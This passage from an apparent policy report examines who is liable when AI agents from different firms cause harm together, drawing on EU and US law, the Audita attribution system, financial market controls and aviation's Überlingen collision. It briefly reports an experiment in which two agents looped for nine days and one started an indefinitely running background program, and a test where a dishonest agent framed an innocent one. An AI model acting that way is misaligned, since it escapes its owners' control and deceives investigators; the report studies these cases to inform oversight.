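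The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court should presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the product lacks a logging function the law requires. If a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, as AI cases may well be, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. This may not be enough when two agents are involved, because the evidence could show that one of them was probably defective without showing which.

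More seriously, the directive leaves out most of the harms described so far. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it covers damage to natural persons, so businesses such as Z and the café cannot claim under it. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. The identity theft victims in IMDA's case would probably get little or nothing.

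Those victims would have to rely on other laws, most of them national. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused a loss, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive might not have helped much with harm between agents anyway. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that its presumption of causation could not apply when the harm comes from how components interact rather than from any one of them.

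### California and the debate in Washington

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more to blame.

Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, considers what happens when an agent from company X passes a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on a third from company Z. None of the three companies can blame its own AI's autonomy, but each can blame the other two. AB 316 does not settle how to divide responsibility among them, and older legal doctrines fit badly:

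- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts. Here the first agent chose the others while it was working.
- Employers answer for their employees because they authorised them to act. Here nobody may have authorised the third agent, and the user may not know that it took part.
- Courts can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each one contributed. Few systems record what passes from one agent to the next.

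Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handover and a verifiable identity for every agent. Legislators could also create a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. The presumption would help when one agent delegates work to others, but not when two agents bargain as equals, because neither is in charge.

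The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. The article also gives legal experts' reasons for doubt. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be liable for the harm. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

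Two proposals in Congress correspond roughly to IMDA's two approaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, both cover a developer's responsibility for its own models but leave open how two developers would share the blame. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that there were still essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

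### Finding out what happened

To win, a claimant must show what went wrong, but when two agents are involved, there may be no defective part to find. Hu and colleagues describe an agent whose add-on skills each passed a safety review but together broke regulations, so reviewing each skill again would not have revealed the problem.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how hard it can be to say who is at fault. The researchers gave several AI agents email, chat and their own files, and ran them on a private server for two weeks. A researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents kept talking for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. They designed a system to coordinate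 with each other, and Flux set up a background program to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues describe an exchange that a researcher started between two AI agents. The owner had left the agents open to strangers, each message was a reasonable reply to the one before, and neither agent stopped. Shapira and colleagues do not claim to know which of the people or organisations involved should be responsible. The cost was trivial, but a similar loop between two companies' purchasing agents might place orders or fill a server.

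The experiment grew out of an earlier misunderstanding. The owner saw two agents replying to each other, assumed they were stuck in a loop and shut one down. The laboratory later discovered that a person had been prompting them every few messages. It could discover this because it had the whole conversation, and both agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5. If the agents had belonged to different companies, each company might have kept only its own agent's records and had a reason not to share them.

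Intent is hard to infer from an AI agent's logs. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts use how an agent pursued its goals, what it predicted and what safeguards it had as proxies for intent, foresight and care when judging the people behind it. A diagram of who influenced whom would help the court divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further and try to calculate each agent's responsibility. Their system works as follows:

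1. Every agent signs its messages with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends.
2. A shared record seals the messages at regular intervals, so that nobody can alter or delete one without leaving a trace.
3. After an accident, the software sets aside any message whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. It reruns the event with some of the remaining messages changed, to see whether the harm would have disappeared.
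5. It grades each agent's responsibility as 1 ÷ (|*X*| + |*W*|). Here *X* is a smallest set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and *W* is any others that have to stay fixed for the test to work. An agent involved in several such sets gets its highest grade.

If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, both would have to change to prevent it, so each gets a grade of ½. When two agents dividing 100 dollars each demanded 60, either could have saved the deal by demanding 40 instead. With that as the alternative, only one message has to change, so each agent gets a grade of 1. The grades measure how much each agent mattered, but because they don't have to add up to 1, a court could not use them directly to divide a bill.

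Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty registered for it beforehand. The two bargaining agents had no duty to demand less than 60, so Audita would report that both caused the failure and neither was at fault. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the facts, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases. Someone therefore has to decide before an accident what duties the agents have to one another, and those duties would be a large part of a safety case for their interaction.

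With duties in place, Audita did well in simulations. Du and Chen created 300 accidents in which no one was to blame, and Audita blamed no one. Language models that read the same records named a culprit every time, even though they could have answered "none". In another test, a dishonest agent arranged events so that an innocent one helped cause the harm. Audita recorded the innocent agent's involvement without finding it at fault, and identified the dishonest agent that had arranged the events.

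Using Audita between rival companies would be harder. An exact rerun requires models that behave identically each time, and rerunning models that a company hosts on its own servers gives only statistical results. Both companies would also have to let an investigator rerun their agents, possibly after retiring those versions. Audita cannot detect anything the agents do outside the shared record. It deals with harms that happen at a definite moment, so it would not suit a case like a year of slightly inflated prices. Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

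### Three firms and one precaution

Even with perfect evidence, dividing the damages among several firms can leave none of them with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose three firms' agents will together cause a loss of 1,000,000 unless someone acts, and any one of the firms could prevent the whole loss for 400,000. Prevention would save society a net 600,000.

If a court will split the loss equally, each firm expects to pay 333,333. A firm that acts alone spends 400,000 to avoid paying 333,333, so it is 66,667 worse off. No firm acts, therefore, and the victims lose 1,000,000. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that in open marketplaces for agents, testing combinations costs the firm that does it but benefits everyone, so each firm does best by spending nothing on testing unless regulators require it to test.

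Joint liability lets victims collect the full amount from whichever firm they choose. That firm can usually recover the other firms' shares, so the effect on prevention depends on how the damages are finally divided among them.

| Who pays | What one firm saves if it prevents the loss | Worth spending 400,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays a third | 333,333 | No |
| Joint liability, and all three firms can pay | 333,333 | No |
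| Joint liability, and one of the other firms is bankrupt | 500,000 | Yes, unless the other solvent firm acts first |
| One named owner pays everything | 1,000,000 | Yes |

Joint liability therefore protects victims better than it prevents harm. It changes a firm's decision only if the firm fears that it won't recover the other firms' shares. In this example, prevention is worthwhile for a firm that sees more than a 10% chance of being left with the whole bill. But if all three firms are that worried, each may wait for another to act, or all three may act separately and spend 1,200,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000,000.

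The firms could instead share the cost of prevention, with each paying 133,333 and saving 200,000. This is the best outcome for all of them, but they would have to know before the accident that their agents would meet. Businesses with a regular supply contract might manage it, while firms whose agents find each other online probably would not.

A named owner avoids this problem because it can act without waiting for anyone. It could also charge the other firms for its work, as a marketplace might through its fees. But if the law names a firm that could prevent the loss only by spending 1,200,000, that firm will save money by letting the harm happen and paying for it. Another firm might have a cheaper remedy but no reason to use it unless the owner could pay or compel it to.

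### What liability can and cannot replace

The great advantage of liability is that no regulator has to predict the harm. An official writing rules for personal assistants might never think of a support agent that opens the wrong folder. If Y and W expect to pay for leaks of any kind, they have a reason to look for such problems themselves, and they know their agents far better than the official does. Liability also covers harms too small to interest a regulator, and it adds little paperwork for a firm whose agents do no damage.

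The incentive works only if the firm has enough money to lose. Suppose the named owner in the three-firm example is a start-up with assets of 300,000. It cannot lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend 400,000 on prevention, even if it could borrow the money. Many firms that build agents on top of frontier models are small, and a firm may have closed by the time a court decides the case. Under the Council of the European Union's text, member states can decide whether to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect from anyone. Such a scheme would help the victims but would not make the start-up more careful.

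Victims also have to sue. If the loss of 1,000,000 falls on 100,000 people, each loses 10, and few will hire a lawyer. A rich owner that expects to compensate fewer than 40% of them will pay less than 400,000 in damages and save money by doing nothing. Group lawsuits can help, but people first have to realise they lost something. Employees in Project Deal who had the weaker agent mostly did not notice they were getting worse prices.

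Even the largest firms cannot pay for catastrophic losses. If a company is worth 10 billion and its agent has a 1% chance of helping to cause a loss of 100 billion, the expected harm is 1 billion. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is 100 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to that much on prevention, although ten times as much could be worthwhile for everyone else. If the loss includes many deaths, no later payment can remedy it.

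Compulsory insurance could help when a start-up cannot pay damages, since its insurer could pay instead. IMDA lists insurance among the questions that need more study. An insurer would probably want to know which other agents a firm's agent deals with and how the firm had tested them together, and it could charge more or refuse cover if the answers were poor. The start-up would then have to make much of the safety argument before its agent ran, and the insurer would review it.

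## Stock markets: duties split between trading firms, brokers and exchanges

Financial regulators in the United States and Europe have divided the work of keeping markets orderly, rather than leaving harm between trading programs to the courts. Competing firms' programs have traded with one another for decades, often within thousandths of a second. Trading firms test their programs, brokers check orders before they reach the market, and exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. A crash in 2010 shows the kind of problem these measures have to address.

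### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September.

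Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the joint report at length. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on, or protect themselves against, moves in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In New York time, events ran as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.
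2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts. Other firms bought contracts and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
3. The high-frequency traders began reselling contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures: between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
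4. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed.
5. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

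The fund's program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. This usually works because a busy market tends to have more buyers, but the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts around, which raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. At 9% of volume, the 27,000 contracts they traded would have justified selling about 2,400 more, although they had bought a net total of only 200.

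Using records of every account that traded the E-mini that week, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net position of the high-frequency traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders also responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. A firm that tested its program on those earlier days would have seen the behaviour that later helped to cause trouble, but had no reason to change it.

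Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of this kind. Varma complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the joint report did not even make the order of events clear. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Even if they were right, such orders move prices mainly through the reactions of other traders and their programs.

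After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from a reference price, according to the joint report quoted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). Suppose a share's reference price was its pre-crash price of $40. An investor who sold it for $15 got it back, but one who sold for $17 lost $23.

Cancelling trades can also discourage the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose a trader bought the share for $15 and resold it for $30 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the trader has to buy another share at $40 to deliver and loses $10. Traders told the regulators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade.

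### Brokers as gatekeepers

In November 2010 the SEC made brokers responsible for checking orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identification codes, but some let customers use those codes to trade directly, without any checks. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), some of these brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC calculated that a malfunctioning program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

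Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker's checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule therefore makes one named party responsible for much of what owning a safety case involves: advance controls, a written record, regular review and a person who vouches for it. Financial firms can afford to comply. The SEC estimates that compliance takes each of 500 brokers 160 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. With outside costs, that comes to about $92,000 per broker.

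The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows what can happen when the controls are weak. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in its order-routing software. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.

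On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept buying and selling because it could not detect that the orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

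The SEC found that Knight, in its yearly review, had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed. A developer writing a safety case could make the same mistake by confirming that its agent obeys a spending limit without considering what the agent might do within that limit.

Knight's trading also affected other traders, giving some better prices and others worse ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But Knight could have prevented the whole incident by monitoring only its own orders, since the fault lay in a single program.

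The same controls would probably not have prevented the Flash Crash. Rule 15c3-5 covers securities, not futures such as the E-mini. Even if it had applied, a broker would have had little reason to treat the order as a mistake, because the fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts. The danger came from how other firms' programs would respond, which the broker could not see.

### European trading firms and exchanges

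EU law requires more of firms that run trading programs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Before using a new trading program or substantially changing one, a firm must have a testing method that ensures the program does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The program must also keep working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must approve its release, and the firm must set limits in advance on the program's orders and positions.

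Each year after release, the firm's risk managers write a validation report, which senior managers must approve. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. It must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The firm remains fully responsible for these duties even if it bought the software from another company.

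The requirement not to contribute to disorderly trading comes close to a safety case for interactions, because it concerns a program's effect on the whole market. But compliance is hard to test, because a firm has to run its tests away from the live market, without its competitors' programs. It could replay the prices of 6 May 2010 to see how its program reacts to a crash. But the recorded prices would not change in response to the program's orders, so the firm could not tell whether its program would have made the crash worse.

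The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, sets rules for exchanges. An exchange must assess its compliance before it launches a trading system and at least once a year afterwards. It must also check its members every year, and it can suspend or expel those that break its conditions. It must be able to show at any time that it has taken all reasonable steps to stop its own systems from contributing to disorderly trading.

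An exchange also has to give its members a way to test their programs against disorderly conditions. Members do not have to use it, and can instead test elsewhere and send the exchange a declaration saying that they have done so and how. The exchange does not have to check the results or whether the test was adequate.

An exchange may accept each trading firm's declaration that it has tested its program, which is a weak point in an otherwise strict system. Each firm knows its own program but not its competitors'. The exchange deals with all the firms, but even if every declaration is true, it could still have no evidence of how the programs behave together.

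### Stopping trading without knowing the cause

An exchange can act on what it sees without understanding what caused it, which is its greatest strength as an environment operator. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the E-mini market, testified to the Senate that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts were active around the time of the crash. Neither the exchange nor any trading firm could have examined all their programs, but the exchange could still see that sales of 1,100 contracts had moved the price by 12.75 points in about half a second.

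The pause that followed was automatic. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. When the exchange's software detects a chain of stop orders that would push the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction, it blocks all trades for five seconds but lets traders add, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery.

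The software applied a fixed limit and stopped trading for five seconds. This did not require knowing why the crash happened, which regulators took almost five months to explain publicly. Unlike developers and deployers, an exchange can therefore promise that a sudden price move beyond a stated size will trigger a pause, however strangely the programs behave.

The pause covered only one market, however, and shares elsewhere kept falling. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that worked across all American exchanges. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. From 2013, price bands replaced these circuit breakers. For most large companies, the bands block trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five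 minutes.

European exchanges have similar duties. Article 18 of RTS 7, reproduced in the British regulator FCA's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second, to have ways of managing sudden price changes, and to be able to request information from members. In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed new standards for circuit breakers in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). Exchanges would have to consider volatility and the number of waiting orders when setting a limit, and disclose more about the limits they choose, according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*.

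Disclosure matters because an exchange earns fees when people trade, so it may prefer limits that rarely stop them. Very tight limits would also cause trouble, because a trader who expects a halt might sell early to avoid being stuck, which would bring the halt closer.

Circuit breakers also miss slow harm. If two sellers' programs gradually learn to charge $16 instead of $14, there is no sudden move to trigger one. To find this kind of harm, an exchange would have to study its records with some idea of what to look for.

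### Who argues that the whole market is safe

Under the American and European rules, the broker vouches for its controls, the trading firm for its programs and the exchange for its systems. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor the duties to test and assess in RTS 6 and RTS 7 require anyone to argue that the market will be safe when all the programs run together. Regulators wrote the rules and investigate failures, but they have not taken responsibility for making that argument.

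This gap could matter more if many firms' AI programs start to make similar choices. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock.

Even a weak tendency to act alike can matter when there are many traders. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell 200 contracts, with equal chances of either. If they decide independently, most purchases and sales cancel out. The typical imbalance, measured as a standard deviation, is 200 × √100 = 2,000 contracts. If each pair of firms' decisions has a correlation of ρ, the imbalance becomes

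200 × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ).

In the auction experiments of Xu and colleagues, bids from agents running on the same language model had a correlation of 0.053. At that correlation, the typical imbalance rises to about 5,000 contracts, close to the 2010 peak of 6,000 held by the fast traders and market makers. Real trading agents may be more or less alike than those in a simulated auction. But no firm would find this danger by testing its own program, because an order for 200 contracts is harmless by itself.

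European regulators have so far concentrated on individual firms. In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national regulators with a section on AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, but that firms should consider its influence in their yearly self-assessments. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions, and should prevent small changes from adding up to a large one that nobody has tested. For example, if ten updates to a model each make orders 3% larger, the final orders are about 34% larger than those the firm tested.

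Linklaters explains that the briefing's advice on checking orders draws on a review that followed a 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. A mistaken order by a Citigroup trader started that crash, so its lessons, like those of the Knight case, are mainly about one firm's controls.

An exchange is the most natural candidate to fill the gap. It could look for groups of members whose orders move together, ask them which models they use, and run joint tests without showing one firm's program to another. Existing rules let it request information and expel members. But it would see only its own market. In 2010 the large sale took place in a futures market, while the most extreme prices appeared on stock exchanges, so regulators, at least, would have to combine the evidence.

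### What general-purpose agents lack

Some of these arrangements could work for agents that shop, negotiate or run errands. The rule that a trading firm answers for software it bought would settle a common argument over who is responsible when a business builds its agent on another company's model. A company that hosts agents could act like a broker and enforce limits itself instead of trusting its customers' assurances. Limits on messages per second would have helped in Anthropic's experiment where agents flooded a shared queue.

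Halting trade is harder to copy because general-purpose agents often have no common venue. An agent marketplace can suspend the deals it hosts, but not those that two agents negotiate by email. An exchange also accepts only a few kinds of message, and software can check the price and quantity in each order. But agents write to one another in ordinary language, so when a support agent sends a customer's agent a link that exposes other people's files, the message may look like any other.

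A circuit breaker also needs something to measure. Share prices give an exchange a single number that reflects what thousands of traders are doing, and a 10% fall means roughly the same thing for every share. No single number covers harms as different as a leaked document, a missed medical appointment and a café without flour. A marketplace where AI systems negotiate could pause when failed negotiations rise from 1% to 10%, but that rate would not show whether the failures had cost the systems' owners ten euros or ten thousand.

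The pause might do more damage than it prevents. Most investors can wait five minutes to sell a share, but if a marketplace stopped every purchasing agent because a few were behaving oddly, a hospital might not get its supplies in time. The marketplace's operator would need to know which deals could wait, and only the deployers could tell it.

Many harms between agents also cannot be reversed. An exchange can cancel a trade because shares and money are entries in a record, though somebody may still lose out. Nobody can make a stranger forget a private document or take back bread that customers have eaten. Because less can be repaired afterwards, safety depends more on the argument made in advance.

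Payment networks come closest to having an exchange's advantages. They can identify who is paying whom, measure everything in money, refuse a suspicious transaction and sometimes reverse one. A payment network could detect that thousands of agents had suddenly started sending orders to the same supplier. But it would miss a failed negotiation, because it handles only deals that reach payment.

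## Aviation: one body argues safety for everyone's aircraft

In European aviation, one public body has argued that different companies' aircraft will be safe together, which nobody in a stock market has to do for trading programs. In August 2001, Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic in Europe, published a safety case for letting airliners fly closer together. It covered aircraft from many manufacturers, flown by competing airlines in the airspace of 40 countries. Less than a year later, two airliners collided over southern Germany, partly because of an interaction that the safety case had left out.

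### Halving the gap

Airliners cruising above 29,000 feet used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically, because older altimeters were inaccurate at those heights. In January 2002 Europe introduced the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), which halved the gap to 1,000 feet for aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Kelly, writing for FlightGlobal before the change, reported that it would create six new flight levels and let some sectors handle 20% more traffic. Eurocontrol warned that a late safety case could affect the decision to go ahead.

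ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, set the target for loss of vertical separation at no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. Technical faults, such as an altimeter that reads wrongly, may account for at most half of that. The rest allows for mistakes by pilots and controllers.

To check such a target, Eurocontrol calculated the risk from how often aircraft pass over one another and how far they stray from their assigned heights. Counting accidents would take too long. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, 95% confidence that the target is met would take 600 million flight hours without an accident. Eurocontrol's later estimates imply about 12 million flight hours a year in Europe, so that would take about 50 years.

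After the change, Eurocontrol checked every year whether the argument still held. Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, organised the check around four claims:

1. **Technical faults stay within their half of the target.** The estimated risk was 2.93 × 10⁻¹¹, about 85 times below the limit.
2. **All vertical errors together stay within the full target.** The estimate was between 0.81 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.97 × 10⁻⁹.
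3. **RVSM has not raised the overall risk of collision en route.** States reported incidents at a similar rate before and after the change.
4. **Eurocontrol has dealt with the problems left open the year before.** It had resolved some and was still working on others.

The evidence came from several parties. Operators needed their national authority's approval to fly at the reduced separation. States sent Eurocontrol reports of aircraft that had left their assigned heights. Other regions later asked states for a written plan as well. ICAO's *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* (2008), which covers Africa, combines a hazard assessment and a collision risk assessment with national safety plans. ICAO's *Safety Plan For the Implementation of RVSM*, a template for the Middle East, has signature spaces for the state's programme managers, its head of control-centre operations and an approving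 authority.

Eurocontrol could check how accurately aircraft kept their height without relying on operators, because ground stations measure the height of aircraft passing overhead. In 2004, 100 of 107 groups of aircraft met the technical requirements, and Eurocontrol worked with operators and manufacturers to correct aircraft that did not. Lewis (2025), in *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe*, puts the operating cost at less than €1 per measurement.

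The evidence about human mistakes was much weaker because it depended on reports from states, and many incidents went unreported. The highest estimate of overall risk was more than three times the previous year's, partly because more states had sent reports. Izquierdo judged the operation "tolerably safe" but concluded that the data could not support the second and third claims with enough confidence.

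### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

If a controller fails to keep two aircraft apart, the last defence is TCAS, a collision avoidance system on board each of them. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the 2002 collision, explains how it works at cruising height:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It works out each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and its direction from the antenna.
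2. Every second, it predicts how close the two aircraft will come. If they are on course to pass too close, it warns the pilots ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before the closest point.
3. At about 35 seconds, it chooses a manoeuvre. The two systems coordinate by data link, so that one pilot hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS avoids making the aircraft cross each other's height, so the lower one normally descends.
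4. Each pilot switches off the autopilot and should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

This only works if both systems follow the same rules, whoever made them. ICAO sets the international requirements, and two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the detailed performance standards. In 2002 the version that met ICAO's requirements was 7.0. According to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the American research organisation MITRE developed the decision logic, and the laboratory helped the US aviation authority look for the logic's limits. Chludzinski (1999) describes a test of about two million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft with TCAS, based on real flight tracks.

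AI developers cannot easily run a test like this, because their agents all differ and the number of pairs to test soon becomes unmanageable. Manufacturers that share the same decision logic need to test it only against itself.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Their paths crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

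The Zurich controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance on the radar system had switched off his visual collision warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but the telephone lines were down too. The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 UTC to tell the Tupolev to descend if the aircraft were to stay properly separated, and he gave the instruction a minute after that.

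| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | Captain orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes his message | TCAS: "climb". Crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend". Crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges and descends faster | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent". Crew obeys |
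| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's message while handling a third aircraft | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb". Crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about either aircraft's TCAS instruction, because the system did not send its instructions to the ground. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

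The investigators found no fault in either TCAS unit. Their instructions would have been safe if both crews had followed them. The Boeing's instruction to descend therefore relied on the operating assumption that the Tupolev would climb, which the Boeing's crew could not check.

### Which instruction to obey

The rules were unclear about what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. ICAO warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to TCAS, but the warning was in an attachment to a mainly technical document. ICAO's operating procedures stated that nothing in them should prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". Controllers had to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but until the report arrived they could still give conflicting instructions.

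Other documents added to the confusion. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual called controllers' instructions the most important protection against collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. A European leaflet said pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions, but the leaflet was not legally binding on either airline. BFU concluded that the rules were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", and listed this among the systemic causes of the accident.

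On 1 October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In May 2004 it again asked for clear and uniform rules. The change required only agreed wording and training, with no new equipment.

However, pilots do not always follow a clear rule. In a study for Eurocontrol, *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, Chabert and Drévillon (2008) assumed that pilots ignored 20% of TCAS instructions, in line with airlines' flight data. A public body can standardise the equipment, but it still relies on airlines to train pilots to use it.

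### What the safety case left out

Eurocontrol's safety case for RVSM assumed that TCAS could only reduce the risk, so a calculation that ignored TCAS would be conservative. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, objected that this showed at most that RVSM was safe without TCAS, although most aircraft had to carry TCAS.

His objection is about averages. Suppose that, without TCAS, 10% of dangerous encounters end in a collision. TCAS cuts this to 1% when both crews obey it, but raises it to 50% when a controller contradicts it. If contradictions occur in 1% of encounters, the average risk with TCAS is

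0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1.5%,

which is far better than 10%. If they occur in 30% of encounters, the average is 15.7%, and TCAS does more harm than good. Whether TCAS helps overall therefore depends on how often each situation arises. Ladkin argued that the safety case needed a calculation of this kind and did not contain one. He did not claim that RVSM was unsafe, only that Eurocontrol had not shown it to be safe.

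The safety case covered false alarms from an older version of TCAS. It described that risk as intolerable in itself but acceptable for the time being, partly because only about 3% of flights used the old version. As far as Ladkin could tell, it did not cover what might go wrong after a genuine alarm, as happened at Überlingen.

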